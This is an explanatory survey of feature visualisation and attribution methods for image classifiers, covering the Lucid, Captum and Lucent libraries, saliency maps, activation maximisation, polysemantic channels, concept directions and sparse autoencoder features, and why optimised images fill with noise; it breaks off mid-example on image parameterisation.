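# Feature visualisation and attribution libraries for neural networks: Lucid, Captum and their successors

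## What feature visualisation and attribution ask of a network

Feature visualisation and attribution are two families of methods for examining what a trained neural network computes. Feature visualisation generates an input, usually an image, that strongly activates a chosen part of the network. Attribution takes an existing input, such as a photograph, and scores how much each part of it contributed to the network's response. Researchers developed both largely on image classifiers, and several open-source libraries now implement them. Lucid generates images for networks written in TensorFlow, Captum computes attributions for networks written in PyTorch, and newer packages cover one or both methods. People use these methods to find out what a model has learned, and sometimes to detect when it relies on the wrong thing.

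### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each category in its training data. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015) examines one such network, a near copy of the well-known 2012 classifier AlexNet. The network was trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. Its input is a colour image of 227 by 227 pixels, or 154,587 numbers.

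Those numbers pass through a stack of layers. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes a convolutional layer as one that slides a set of small learned filters across the output of the layer below and replaces every negative result with zero. Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, a step called pooling. A neuron is one filter applied at one position, and its activation is the number it produces for a given image. A channel is all the neurons that apply the same filter. The last convolutional layer of the example network, conv5, has 256 channels, each a grid of 13 by 13 neurons, so it has 43,264 neurons in all. One can draw a channel as a tiny greyscale picture that is bright wherever the input matches the filter. A unit is any part of the network whose activation one can read: a neuron, a channel or an output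 score.

Filters match different patterns at different depths. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer of their network, textures such as mesh in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in varied poses in the fifth. Nobody labels these intermediate patterns for the network. ImageNet has no category for faces, yet Yosinski and colleagues found that channel 151 in conv5 responded to the faces of people, cats and lions.

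The last layers combine all this into 1,000 raw class scores, or logits. Softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. Each probability therefore depends on the logits of every class, which matters when someone wants to study only one. If a three-class network gives a photograph logits of 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for ball, the probability of dog is 67%. If the cat and ball logits each fall by one, the probability of dog rises to 84%, although the dog logit is unchanged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used logits for this reason.

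The gradient of an activation lists how fast that activation would rise or fall with a small increase in each of the numbers it depends on. Training uses gradients with respect to the network's weights, the numbers inside the filters, to adjust those weights. Feature visualisation and many attribution methods keep the weights fixed and take the gradient with respect to the image. A single backward pass through the network computes all 154,587 values in that gradient.

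### Two questions about the same unit

*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) distinguishes feature visualisation, which generates examples to show what a network or part of it responds to, from attribution, which studies which part of an example makes the network activate as it does. The paper studies GoogLeNet, a classifier built on the Inception design introduced in *Going Deeper With Convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2015). It notes that the terms were not yet standard and that some earlier work had used "feature visualization" for attribution. Zeiler and Fergus, for example, use the phrase for showing which parts of real photographs activate a channel. Anyone reading papers from before 2017 therefore has to check which method the phrase refers to.

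Feature visualisation generates a picture of what a channel in a network responds to, without needing a photograph as input. The software starts from random noise, computes the gradient of the channel's activation with respect to every pixel, moves each pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation, and repeats. If the process works, a channel that responds to dogs' faces produces a picture containing snouts and eyes.

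Attribution starts by running the photograph through the network and measuring how strongly the channel responds. It then gives each pixel a score for its share of that response. Pixels on the dog's face should score high, and pixels on the ball should score close to zero. The same method can score each channel, including the dog-face channel, for how much it contributed to the "Pomeranian" logit for this one photograph.

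Simonyan and colleagues got both kinds of result from one gradient. Write S(*I*) for the logit of some class when the input is the image *I*. To picture the class, they searched for the image that maximises

S(*I*) − λ‖*I*‖²

where the second term penalises large pixel values and λ sets how heavy the penalty is. They began with a blank image and climbed the gradient. To explain one particular photograph, they computed the gradient of S at that photograph once, and shaded each pixel by the largest gradient, ignoring sign, among its three colour values. The justification is that for very small changes to the photograph, S behaves like a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient supplies the weights. Such a picture is a saliency map. Strictly, it records how sensitive the score is to tiny changes in each pixel, which is narrower than how much the pixel contributed, and several of the methods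 in Captum try to close that gap.

There was some evidence that the maps highlight the correct object. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although they had not trained their network on object locations. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which was trained on locations. The error rate is at best a rough guide to the maps' accuracy, because it also depends on how well the network classified the images and on a separate colour-matching step that extended the highlighted patch to the rest of the object.

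Zeiler and Fergus used a more direct method. They slid a grey square across a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, and at each position recorded the total activation of the fifth-layer channel that had responded most strongly to the uncovered picture and the probability of the correct class. Hiding the dog's face reduced both. With the face hidden and the ball in view, the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, however, the strongest channel responded to lettering on the car, while the classification depended most on a wheel. Attributions for a hidden unit and for the output can therefore highlight different parts of the same picture, so a saliency map is hard to interpret without knowing which activation it explains.

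### Maximally activating examples

A simpler way to find out what a unit responds to is to run every image in a dataset through the network and record the unit's activation for each. The images with the highest activations are called the unit's maximally activating examples. This method needs no gradients. Yosinski and colleagues call it dataset-centric, because it needs data as well as a network, and contrast it with network-centric methods such as generating an image from scratch. Its main attraction is that the images are real, so an odd texture in one is not an artefact of the procedure.

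The examples that most activate a channel can be hard to interpret. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) raised the first objections. It is unclear how many examples to keep, how to work out what they have in common, and which part of each one caused the activation. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on these methods, illustrates the last point with images that show a dog and a tennis ball together. If such images activate a channel, a viewer cannot tell whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or the pair. Zeiler and Fergus found a real case in which the nine image patches that most activated a fifth-layer channel seemed to have little in common. They then traced each activation back to the pixels with an attribution method called a "deconvnet", which runs the network's operations in reverse, and found that the channel was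 responding to the grass in the background.

Looking only at the top-ranked images can also hide part of what a unit does. Yosinski and colleagues found that the top nine images for another conv5 channel, number 2, suggested that it detected dogs' faces. But when they ran the network on a scene with a flowered blanket, the channel also responded to the flowers. Images generated for the channel contained traces of flowers, though none of the top nine did. They noticed this one channel while browsing, so the example shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

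Olah and colleagues argue for generated images because optimisation can separate what causes an activation from what merely appears alongside the cause. They concede that optimisation usually yields one extreme example, whereas a dataset can supply varied ones, including images that activate the unit only moderately. Their article shows generated images and dataset examples side by side for many units, which is probably sensible.

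### The tools before Lucid

Erhan and colleagues, at the University of Montreal, had moved from searching to generating by asking why the search should stop at the dataset. Any input would do, so long as it activated the unit. They posed the task as an optimisation problem and named it activation maximisation:

*x*\* = arg max *h*(*x*), subject to ‖*x*‖ = ρ

Here *h*(*x*) is the unit's activation for the input *x*. The constraint fixes the input's overall size, so the activation cannot grow merely because every pixel gets more extreme. They started from random pixels, stepped along the gradient, rescaled the image to the average size of the training examples after each step, and stopped once the activation levelled off.

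Erhan and colleagues used small networks trained on handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. They tried nine random starting points and found, to their surprise, that most led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. They also fed each pattern to the other units, and it mostly activated the unit they had made it for. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, the runs no longer settled on one pattern. They suspected that the method had worked earlier because the data were so simple.

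Plain gradient ascent runs into a different problem with larger classifiers. Yosinski and colleagues describe the results as "hacks", meaning extreme pixel values and fine repeating patterns that raise a unit's activation without resembling anything in a photograph. Most later work on feature visualisation, including Lucid, has had to find ways to prevent these patterns.

The method reached a wide public in June 2015, when three Google engineers published *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which showed images generated from noise for particular classes. To reduce noise in the results, they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. The images for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. The engineers guessed that perhaps none of the training photographs showed a dumbbell without someone holding it. This is plausible, but they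 did not report checking the photographs or retraining the network.

They also took an existing picture, chose a whole layer instead of a single unit, and amplified whatever that layer already detected in the picture. A cloud that faintly resembled a bird became more like a bird with each pass. Lower layers added strokes and ornament, and higher layers added entire animals and buildings. Two weeks later, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code in *DeepDream* (2015) as a notebook in which users could supply an image and set the layer, the number of iterations and the amount of zoom. DeepDream became better known as a way of making art. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes DeepDream as showing what was "interesting to the network", and the 2017 article as the step to individual neurons.

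Yosinski and colleagues designed their Deep Visualization Toolbox for inspection. A user could watch every channel of a layer respond live to a webcam, then select one to see an enlarged map of its activations, images generated for it, the nine training images that activated it most, and deconvnet tracings of those nine. The user could quickly test a channel by moving, covering their face or holding up an object. The researchers noticed in this way that a conv5 channel for faces stayed steady through changes of pose and lighting, while the class probabilities fluctuated with camera noise alone.

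To generate the images, they alternated each gradient step with a clean-up step that shrank large pixel values, blurred the picture, or set unimportant pixels to zero. They tried 300 random combinations of settings and kept four whose results complemented one another. They report that a person can nearly always guess the class from a set of images made with these settings. This is weaker evidence about the network than it sounds, because they chose the settings by looking at the results.

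The live display in the *Deep Visualization Toolbox* worked with any network that ran in Caffe, the framework that DeepDream also used. According to the toolbox's README, as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, finding the top nine images for all units took 40 hours, so the toolbox included ready-made pictures of the units in one network and left users to compute them for other networks. The toolbox also needed a modified copy of Caffe. With the standard copy, switching to the gradient or deconvnet view produced an error because the function the toolbox called did not exist.

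### Why inspection code breaks

That error is typical of the field because of what a framework does. A framework is software for defining, training and running neural networks. It stores images, weights and activations as tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. It does the arithmetic on graphics processors and computes gradients automatically. The two most important frameworks for the libraries are TensorFlow, which Google developed, and PyTorch, a Python package whose latest release, *torch 2.15.0*, dates from 28 October 2026.

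Inspection code needs values from the middle of a network's computation, not just the final output used for classification, and each framework gives access to them in its own way. PyTorch uses hooks. As DigitalOcean's tutorial explains, a hook is a function that the user attaches to a tensor or module (PyTorch's term for a layer or group of layers) and that PyTorch calls during the forward or backward pass. The function can copy or change the activations.

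In TensorFlow 1, the programmer first built a graph, a complete description of the computation, and then used a "session" to calculate particular tensors in it. An inspection tool could find a layer in the graph by name and run only the operations leading up to it. TensorFlow 2 executes each line immediately, as ordinary Python does. According to TensorFlow's migration guide, tensors have no names in this mode. Names survive inside compiled functions, but they will probably differ from the old ones, and a program can no longer run only part of such a function. A tool that looks for a layer by its old name finds nothing. A few of the old functions for listing a network's variables may return an empty list without any error, which makes the problem harder to spot.

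PyTorch also changes, though less abruptly. Its developers have deprecated *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_backward_hook*, which attaches a gradient hook to every module at once, and warn that its behaviour will change in future versions. An attribution tool that relies on this function could then keep running but return different scores.

Moving inspection code between TensorFlow and PyTorch means rewriting every line that interacts with the network. The frameworks also order an image's dimensions differently. TensorFlow normally puts channels last and PyTorch puts them before height and width, so an index that selects a channel in one can select a column of pixels in the other. Lucid was written for TensorFlow 1, and other programmers later adapted its code for PyTorch as a separate package, *torch-lucent*.

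## Which part of a network to visualise: neurons, channels, directions and learned features

Feature visualisation generates an image by increasing a chosen number, called the objective. The choice of objective determines what the image can reveal. *Feature Visualization* lists five common objectives. In the table, *a*(*x*, *y*, *z*) is the activation of channel *z* at position (*x*, *y*) in a chosen layer, and *S*ₖ is the logit for class *k*.

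| Target | Objective | Effect of increasing it |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron | *a*(*x*, *y*, *z*) | Draws a pattern once, in the part of the image that feeds the neuron |
| A channel | Σ *a*(*x*, *y*, *z*) over all positions | Repeats the pattern across the image |
| A whole layer (DeepDream) | Σ *a*(*x*, *y*, *z*)² over all positions and channels | Exaggerates whatever the layer already detects |
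| A class logit | *S*ₖ | Adds evidence for the class |
| A class probability | exp(*S*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ) | Adds evidence for the class or removes evidence for the others |

The neurons in a channel share a filter, so the neuron and channel objectives usually produce similar patterns. The article used the channel objective for most of its images.

The DeepDream objective squares each activation *a*. The gradient of *a*² is 2*a* times the gradient of *a*, so a neuron with an activation of 4 gets four times the weight of a neuron with an activation of 1, and an inactive neuron gets none. This is why DeepDream could turn a vaguely bird-like cloud into a bird. It also means that the result depends heavily on the starting picture and reveals little about any one channel.

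### Logits and probabilities

*Feature Visualization* reports that optimising logits produces better-looking images than optimising probabilities. The standard explanation is that the optimiser can raise a class's probability by removing anything that resembles the other 999 classes, without adding much that resembles the chosen one.

The competing explanation is that softmax makes the optimisation harder. Writing *p*ₖ for the probability of class *k*, its gradient is

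∇*p*ₖ = *p*ₖ (∇*S*ₖ − Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ∇*S*ⱼ)

An image of noise may give the chosen class a probability of about one in a thousand, in which case the factor *p*ₖ makes the gradient tiny. Maximising the logarithm of the probability, *S*ₖ − log Σⱼ exp(*S*ⱼ), removes that factor and has the same best image. This should help if tiny gradients are the main problem, but the researchers found that it seemed no better than maximising the raw probability. Their finding fits the standard explanation better, because lowering the other logits still increases the logarithm. However, they report it only as their experience, without measurements. They add that probabilities can work well when a second network, trained to produce realistic images, constrains the image.

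### A channel for cats, foxes and cars

A generated image is easiest to interpret if its target responds to one kind of thing, but channel 55 in GoogLeNet's layer mixed4e responds to several. *Feature Visualization* generated several images for this channel together, with an extra term in the objective that rewards differences between them. The results included cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars for the same channel, and calls a unit that responds to several unrelated things polysemantic.

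Olah and colleagues point out that the images generated for channel 55 contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bodywork, "not some subtle shared feature". They therefore reject the idea that the channel detects a face-like layout, with a car's headlights as the eyes. The legs are probably the best evidence, since they look nothing like a face. But this is a judgement by eye, and the 2017 article concedes that rewarding differences between images can make unrelated objects appear. For curve detectors in an earlier layer, Olah and colleagues also drew artificial curves and measured the response at each angle. A similar test on channel 55, perhaps using cars with the headlights painted out, would be more convincing than further generated images.

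Most channels may be easier to describe. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) studied an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and asked people whether existing descriptions of its channels fitted the image patches that activated each channel most. People agreed with the description for 194 of the 256 channels in conv5, and for 57 of the 96 in the first layer. These figures may be too high, because people did not see patches that activated the channels more weakly.

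Polysemantic units also make it harder to trace how a network works. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relationships. They suspect that polysemanticity is caused by superposition, in which a network spreads each feature over many neurons to store more features than it has neurons. For example, two neurons can store three features if the features correspond to directions 120 degrees apart. Each neuron then helps represent at least two features, so neither is a good label for any of them.

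### Random directions

If a network spreads features over several neurons, the natural target is a weighted combination of neurons, or direction. Let **a**(*I*) be the activations of a layer's channels at one position for the image *I*, and let **v** be a list of weights, one per channel. The objective is

⟨**a**(*I*), **v**⟩ = Σ *v*(*z*) *a*(*z*) over all channels *z*

An ordinary neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0. *Feature Visualization* gives an example with two non-zero weights, in which adding a "black and white" neuron to a "mosaic" neuron produces a black-and-white mosaic.

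There are infinitely many directions, and researchers have disagreed about whether the neurons' own directions are special. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found the real images that scored highest for single units and for random directions in a handwritten-digit network and in AlexNet. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common with each other as those for a single unit, and Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there was no distinction between units and random directions.

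The evidence was a few rows of pictures, judged by eye. The digit test is also easy to pass, because with only ten kinds of digit, the top images for almost any direction will look alike. Several of the rows consist mostly of 2s or 5s.

Bau and colleagues replaced the visual judgement with a count of the concepts that channels detect. They assembled images in which people had labelled the pixels belonging to each of 1,197 concepts, such as objects, materials and colours. For each channel, they marked the positions where its activation was in the top 0.5% and compared the marked area with the labelled area for each concept. A channel counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap exceeded 4% of the combined area, a lenient threshold. They then applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's conv5, so that each new channel was a random mixture of the old ones. This reduced the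 number of distinct concepts with a detector by 80%.

The rotation loses no information, because the next layer can undo it and leave the network's outputs unchanged. The drop must therefore come from how the concepts line up with individual neurons. The extended paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in both networks it tested. The method cannot count concepts missing from the labelled images, but this limitation applies both before and after the rotation.

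The two results are less contradictory than they look. A fifth of the concepts still had a detector after the rotation, so anyone browsing random directions will find some that make sense. *Feature Visualization* likewise reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do. These results leave open whether some other set of directions is more interpretable than neurons.

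Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, found directions in an early layer of an image classifier that scored higher on a measure of interpretability than the layer's 256 neurons. They clustered the layer's activations and treated each cluster's centre as a direction. The score was how similar the top five images for each direction or neuron were, according to an automatic measure of visual similarity. This score may favour the cluster directions, because clustering looks for groups of images with similar activations. They chose an early layer because the automatic measure matched human judgements well only in early layers.

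### Directions from examples and from factorisation

A user who has a concept in mind can build a direction for it. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced this method as TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). The user collects pictures that show the concept, such as stripes, and others that do not. The software runs both sets through the network and fits a linear classifier that separates their activations at one layer. The concept activation vector **v** is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations of the striped pictures.

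For each image, TCAV then takes the dot product of **v** with the gradient of the class logit at that layer, which measures how the logit would change if the activations moved slightly along **v**. The score is the share of the class's images for which the logit would rise. If it would rise for 80 of 100 zebra photographs, the score for stripes is 0.8. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of testing whether the concept "woman" matters when a model predicts that someone is a doctor. A saliency map could not show this, because it scores pixels rather than concepts.

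TCAV does not require retraining the network or having labels for the concept in its original training data. But it can only test concepts that someone thinks to propose. A linear classifier can find a direction separating almost any two small sets of pictures, so it is sensible to compare the concept's score with scores from randomly chosen sets.

*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) finds directions without labels. It takes crops from images of one class and records a layer's non-negative activations in a matrix **A**, with one row per crop. It then approximates **A** as the product **UW** of two smaller non-negative matrices. Each row of **W** is a direction, and **U** records how strongly each crop expresses it. If a direction seems to mix several things, the method can repeat the factorisation in an earlier layer. It also estimates how much each direction affects the class score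 and maps where the direction occurs in an image.

Their main example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a ResNet50 classifier labels "shovel". CRAFT attributes the error mostly to two directions, which the researchers call "dirt" and "ski pants". They suggest that the network learned both from pictures of people shovelling. The explanation is plausible, but people supplied the names after looking at the crops. In a later thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024) also generated images for the extracted directions, which gives a second way to check a name.

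### Sparse autoencoder features in vision models

A sparse autoencoder also learns a set of directions, usually more of them than the layer has neurons. Its encoder converts a layer's activations **a** into a longer list of feature activations **z**, and its decoder rebuilds an approximation **â** from that list. In the basic version, training minimises

‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ Σ |*z*ᵢ|

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second pushes most feature activations towards zero, so that the model has to reconstruct each image from a few features. Researchers hope that each feature will then represent one thing.

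Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). One channel in layer mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, two that each responded to one of the curves and one that still responded to both. With a heavier sparsity penalty, the double-curve feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. Other features responded to curves at angles that no single neuron covered. Gorton describes these as examples, not a systematic survey, and does not report what happens to the channel for cats and cars.

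Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, combined generated images, attribution and editing. The main experiment used ResNet-18, a small convolutional classifier, on ten ImageNet classes. Flovik trained an autoencoder on the 512 activations just before the final layer, then generated an image by maximising

φ(*I*) − λ₁‖*I*‖² − λ₂TV(*I*)

where φ is the chosen feature's activation and TV adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. For the feature most active on golf balls, round shapes emerged from the noise and then took on a golf ball's texture. Heatmaps computed from the same feature's gradient highlighted the ball in a real photograph.

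Flovik also shrank the final-layer weights on the activations that a feature contributes to. Suppressing the main "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches to almost zero and barely affected the other classes. A feature for towers was active on both churches and petrol pumps, but suppressing it mainly reduced accuracy on petrol pumps, perhaps because churches have other distinctive parts.

The edits show that these features affect the output, which is stronger evidence than a convincing picture. But the autoencoder sits directly before the classifier, and there are only ten classes, so a feature can be little more than a copy of a class. The golf-ball image, the only generated image in the paper, may therefore differ little from one generated for the golf-ball logit. Flovik repeated the edits on a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, but showed only heatmaps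 for its features.

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) trained one shared set of 6,144 features on three vision transformers, DINOv2, SigLIP and ViT, then generated images for the same feature in each model. Curves, crosses and keypads were recognisable in all three, though the simpler patterns were larger for DINOv2. One feature highlighted brown grass in photographs, but some of its generated images also contained birds. The label "brown grass" was therefore probably incomplete, which the photographs alone had not revealed.

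Work from 2026 relies more on other ways to describe features. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) interprets each feature from the 50 real image patches that activate it most, then removes eight features to see whether predictions change. The researchers chose those eight partly because they were easy to interpret, so the result may not hold for other features. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) instead activates a feature artificially inside the vision model and has a language model describe the effect.

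It is much less certain whether the features are interpretable in general. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset. They gave a language model captions of image patches and asked it to infer what activated a feature, then predict the feature's activations on other images. The autoencoders captured 89% to 99% of the variation in the original activations, but the average correlation between predicted and actual feature activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. This correlation did not track an existing measure of whether a feature stands for one thing. Captions lose visual detail, which may explain some of the low scores.

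In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) compared fully trained autoencoders with versions whose directions or activation patterns they had restricted to random values. The restricted versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones, and did about as well when used to edit a model's behaviour. Flovik's experiments include no random directions, so it is hard to know how much of their success depends on the learned features.

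### What a tool needs to visualise a direction

A tool needs only a layer and a channel number to visualise a channel, but for a direction it needs the layer and a full list of weights. It then computes the dot product of the weights and the activations, at one position or at all of them. The dot product can be misleading because it grows with the size of the activations. Suppose a layer has two channels and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Activations of (3, 4) point exactly along the direction but score 5, less than the 6 for activations of (10, 0), which do not. A tool can correct for this by also rewarding a small angle between the activations and the direction.

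To visualise a feature from a sparse autoencoder, the tool must run the image through the vision model and then the encoder, and carry the gradient back through both. Flovik does this, as do Thasarathan and colleagues. Some encoders keep only the few strongest features and set the rest to zero. A feature that is zero on the starting noise provides no gradient, so the tool may need to maximise the feature's value before this cut-off. Flovik's features can also take negative values, and maximising one that a class uses negatively would produce the opposite of what the class relies on.

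Values below the maximum are also worth visualising. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) generated images at 32 evenly spaced points along each direction, from the lowest observed value to the highest, to show how the pattern changed.

Saved images of learned features are also harder to reuse. A library can publish one gallery for all the channels of a popular network, but a gallery of learned features applies only to the autoencoder that produced them. Flovik trained ten autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting points and got ten different sets of features. The vision model has to match as well. Gorton used Lucent, the PyTorch adaptation of Lucid, and found that its copy of InceptionV1 handled one normalisation step differently from the TensorFlow original. This significantly changed the model's behaviour,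 and Gorton had to correct it before comparing the new features with the neurons described by earlier researchers.

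## How Lucid turns an activation into a picture

Google released Lucid in March 2018 as a successor to DeepDream. Its basic method is the activation maximisation of Erhan and colleagues, but it has new ways of storing the image and of altering it before each measurement. Both affect the picture, so a reader needs to know about them before treating it as evidence about the unit.

### The optimisation loop

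In outline, the software runs this loop:

```
parameters = small random numbers
repeat 512 times:
    image       = make_image(parameters)
    view        = shift, scale and rotate image at random
    activations = model(view)
    score       = objective(activations)
    gradient    = slope of score with respect to parameters
    parameters  = parameters + small step along gradient
return make_image(parameters)
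```

The parameters are the numbers that describe the image, which in the simplest case are its pixel values. Lucent, the PyTorch version, draws the starting numbers with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the first image is almost uniform grey. The gradient then passes backwards from the score through the network to the view, and from there to the image and its parameters. Each pass uses a new random view, so later steps tend to reverse a change that helped only at one exact position.

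Lucid's tutorial uses channel 476 of GoogLeNet's layer mixed4a as its example. It takes the channel's values before the network replaces negative ones with zero, so that even a grey image provides a gradient.

The loop stops after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the score has levelled off. Lucid's default is 512 steps, but the images in *Feature Visualization* took 2,560, and according to Lucid's notebooks, shorter runs produce less saturated colours. The notebooks also show that different random starts give different layouts for the same channel, so the position of an eye or a wheel in one of these pictures has no particular meaning. A run sometimes produces a plain grey image, which is not evidence that the channel detects nothing. According to Lucent's documentation, this probably happens because the optimiser cannot find a slightly better image nearby, and stronger starting noise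 may help.

### Why plain pixels produce noise

Optimising pixels directly, without the random transformations, fills the image with the fine patterns that Yosinski and colleagues called "hacks". Tuning the step size does not prevent this. *Feature Visualization* reports that a long run usually brings out some of what the neuron detects, but the noise still dominates. The paper suggests a close link with adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often invisibly, to make a network give a wrong answer. It does not fully explain the patterns, but it traces an important part of them to strided convolutions and pooling.

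A strided convolution moves its filter two or more pixels at a time. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that this can leave a regular pattern in the gradient. A filter three pixels wide that moves along a row two pixels at a time covers every second pixel twice and the pixels in between once. If its weights are equal, half the pixels get twice the gradient of the others. In two dimensions the unevenness multiplies, so some pixels get four times the gradient of others, whatever the image shows.

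A filter whose width is a multiple of the stride covers every pixel equally, but its weights can still leave a pattern in the gradient. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 2-by-2 filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1 that moves two pixels at a time. Each pixel is multiplied by only one of the four weights, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 at three pixels in every 2-by-2 block and −1 at the fourth. If the filter moved one pixel at a time, every pixel away from the edges would be multiplied by each of the four weights in turn, and the gradient at all of those pixels would be 2.

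Max pooling adds a less regular kind of noise because the backward pass sends the whole gradient to the largest value in each neighbourhood. In GoogLeNet, the gradient for a neuron in mixed4a passes through three max-pooling layers before it reaches the image.

*Saliency Strikes Back* (Muzellec, Fel and colleagues, 2023) measured how much fine detail the gradient contained at each layer of a ResNet50. The amount jumped at every max-pooling step, and an untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend. Replacing max pooling with average pooling, which spreads the gradient evenly, made a clear difference. An untrained network has not learned to detect anything, so at least this part of the noise comes from the architecture. The experiment concerned saliency maps, which use the gradient once. Feature visualisation adds hundreds of gradients to the same image, so a recurring pattern has more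 chance to build up.

The noise does raise the activation, however. In Lucid's tutorial, channel 476's activation after 512 steps is highest with the least protection against noise. It reaches 2,420 without transformations, 1,853 with random shifts of up to two pixels, and 1,196 with larger shifts, scaling and rotation. These are single runs, and the software measures activation on the transformed image, so the exact differences mean little. But they do show that a high activation is a poor guide to whether a picture is informative.

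### Penalties, transformations and learned priors

An image optimised without constraints fills with noise. *Feature Visualization* divides the remedies into frequency penalties, robustness to transformations, and learned priors, and places them on a scale between unconstrained optimisation and a search through real photographs.

**Frequency penalties** discourage rapid changes between neighbouring pixels. One version subtracts the total variation, the same term that Flovik used, from the objective. Another blurs the image slightly at every step:

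image ← (1 − *k*) · image + *k* · blur(image)

where *k* sets the strength. Lucid's notebook on noise uses both, together with a penalty for moving away from mid-grey. Blurring weakens each wave in the image according to how fine it is, which removes noise but also softens edges. A bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving its strong edges, reduces this problem slightly. The penalty has no way to tell whether fine detail is noise or the thing that the unit detects. A channel that responds to mesh or fur could come out looking like a detector for smooth blobs.

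**Robustness to transformations** comes from the random step in the loop. For the published images, the researchers added a 16-pixel border, shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to five degrees, shifted it again by up to eight pixels, and cropped off the border. Shifting also evens out the gradients that cause the noise. In the 2-by-2 example, a pixel that takes each of the four positions in the block in turn has gradients of 1, 1, 1 and −1, which average 0.5, and every other pixel has the same average. Odena and colleagues found that DeepDream produced severe artefacts when it always used one position and milder ones when it moved the image at each step. *VITAL* (2025) still shifts its image at every step.

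Rotating and scaling the image mean that a pattern has to work at several sizes and angles. If a unit responds only to stripes of one exact width, the picture will understate how selective it is. Rotating and scaling also blend neighbouring pixels, so they act partly as a blur.

**Learned priors** restrict the search to images that resemble real ones. They often use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from photographs. The software then adjusts the generator's input numbers instead of the pixels. Another approach penalises patches of the image that differ greatly from every patch in the training photographs.

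These pictures look the most realistic, but it may be unclear which parts came from the unit and which from the prior. If a channel responds to fur, a generator that has learned to draw whole animals might draw a whole dog. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), which proposes a different constraint, says that such methods produce readable pictures even for large networks but are subject to major biases. It considers frequency penalties and transformations more faithful, because they depend only on the network being studied, but finds that they fail on large modern classifiers.

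When a user wants to find out what a unit responds to, adding false detail to the picture seems worse than leaving real detail out. A user who suspects that a penalty has hidden some detail can weaken it and run the loop again, but it is harder to remove what a generator has learned about dogs. By default, Lucid relies on transformations and a particular way of storing the image, and uses no learned prior.

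### Two pictures of the same unit

The way the software stores an image can change the result even when the unit and the objective stay the same. The smallest useful example has four pixels in a row. Suppose a unit multiplies them by the weights (3, −1, 3, −1) and adds the results. These weights combine a coarse pattern, in which all the pixels are equal, with a fine pattern of alternating stripes:

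(3, −1, 3, −1) = 1 × (1, 1, 1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1, 1, −1)

Start from an image of zeros and let the parameters be the four pixels. The gradient is the list of weights, so one step of size 0.1 gives

(0.3, −0.1, 0.3, −0.1)

This image contains 0.1 of the coarse pattern and 0.2 of the fine one, a ratio of fine to coarse of 2.

Now let the parameters be the amounts of the two patterns, *c* and *f*, and multiply the fine pattern by 1/4 when building the image:

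image = *c* × (1, 1, 1, 1) + *f* × ¼ × (1, −1, 1, −1)

Raising *c* by 1 raises the activation by 3 − 1 + 3 − 1 = 4. Raising *f* by 1 raises it by ¼ × (3 + 1 + 3 + 1) = 2. The same step of 0.1 therefore sets *c* to 0.4 and *f* to 0.2, and the image is

(0.45, 0.35, 0.45, 0.35)

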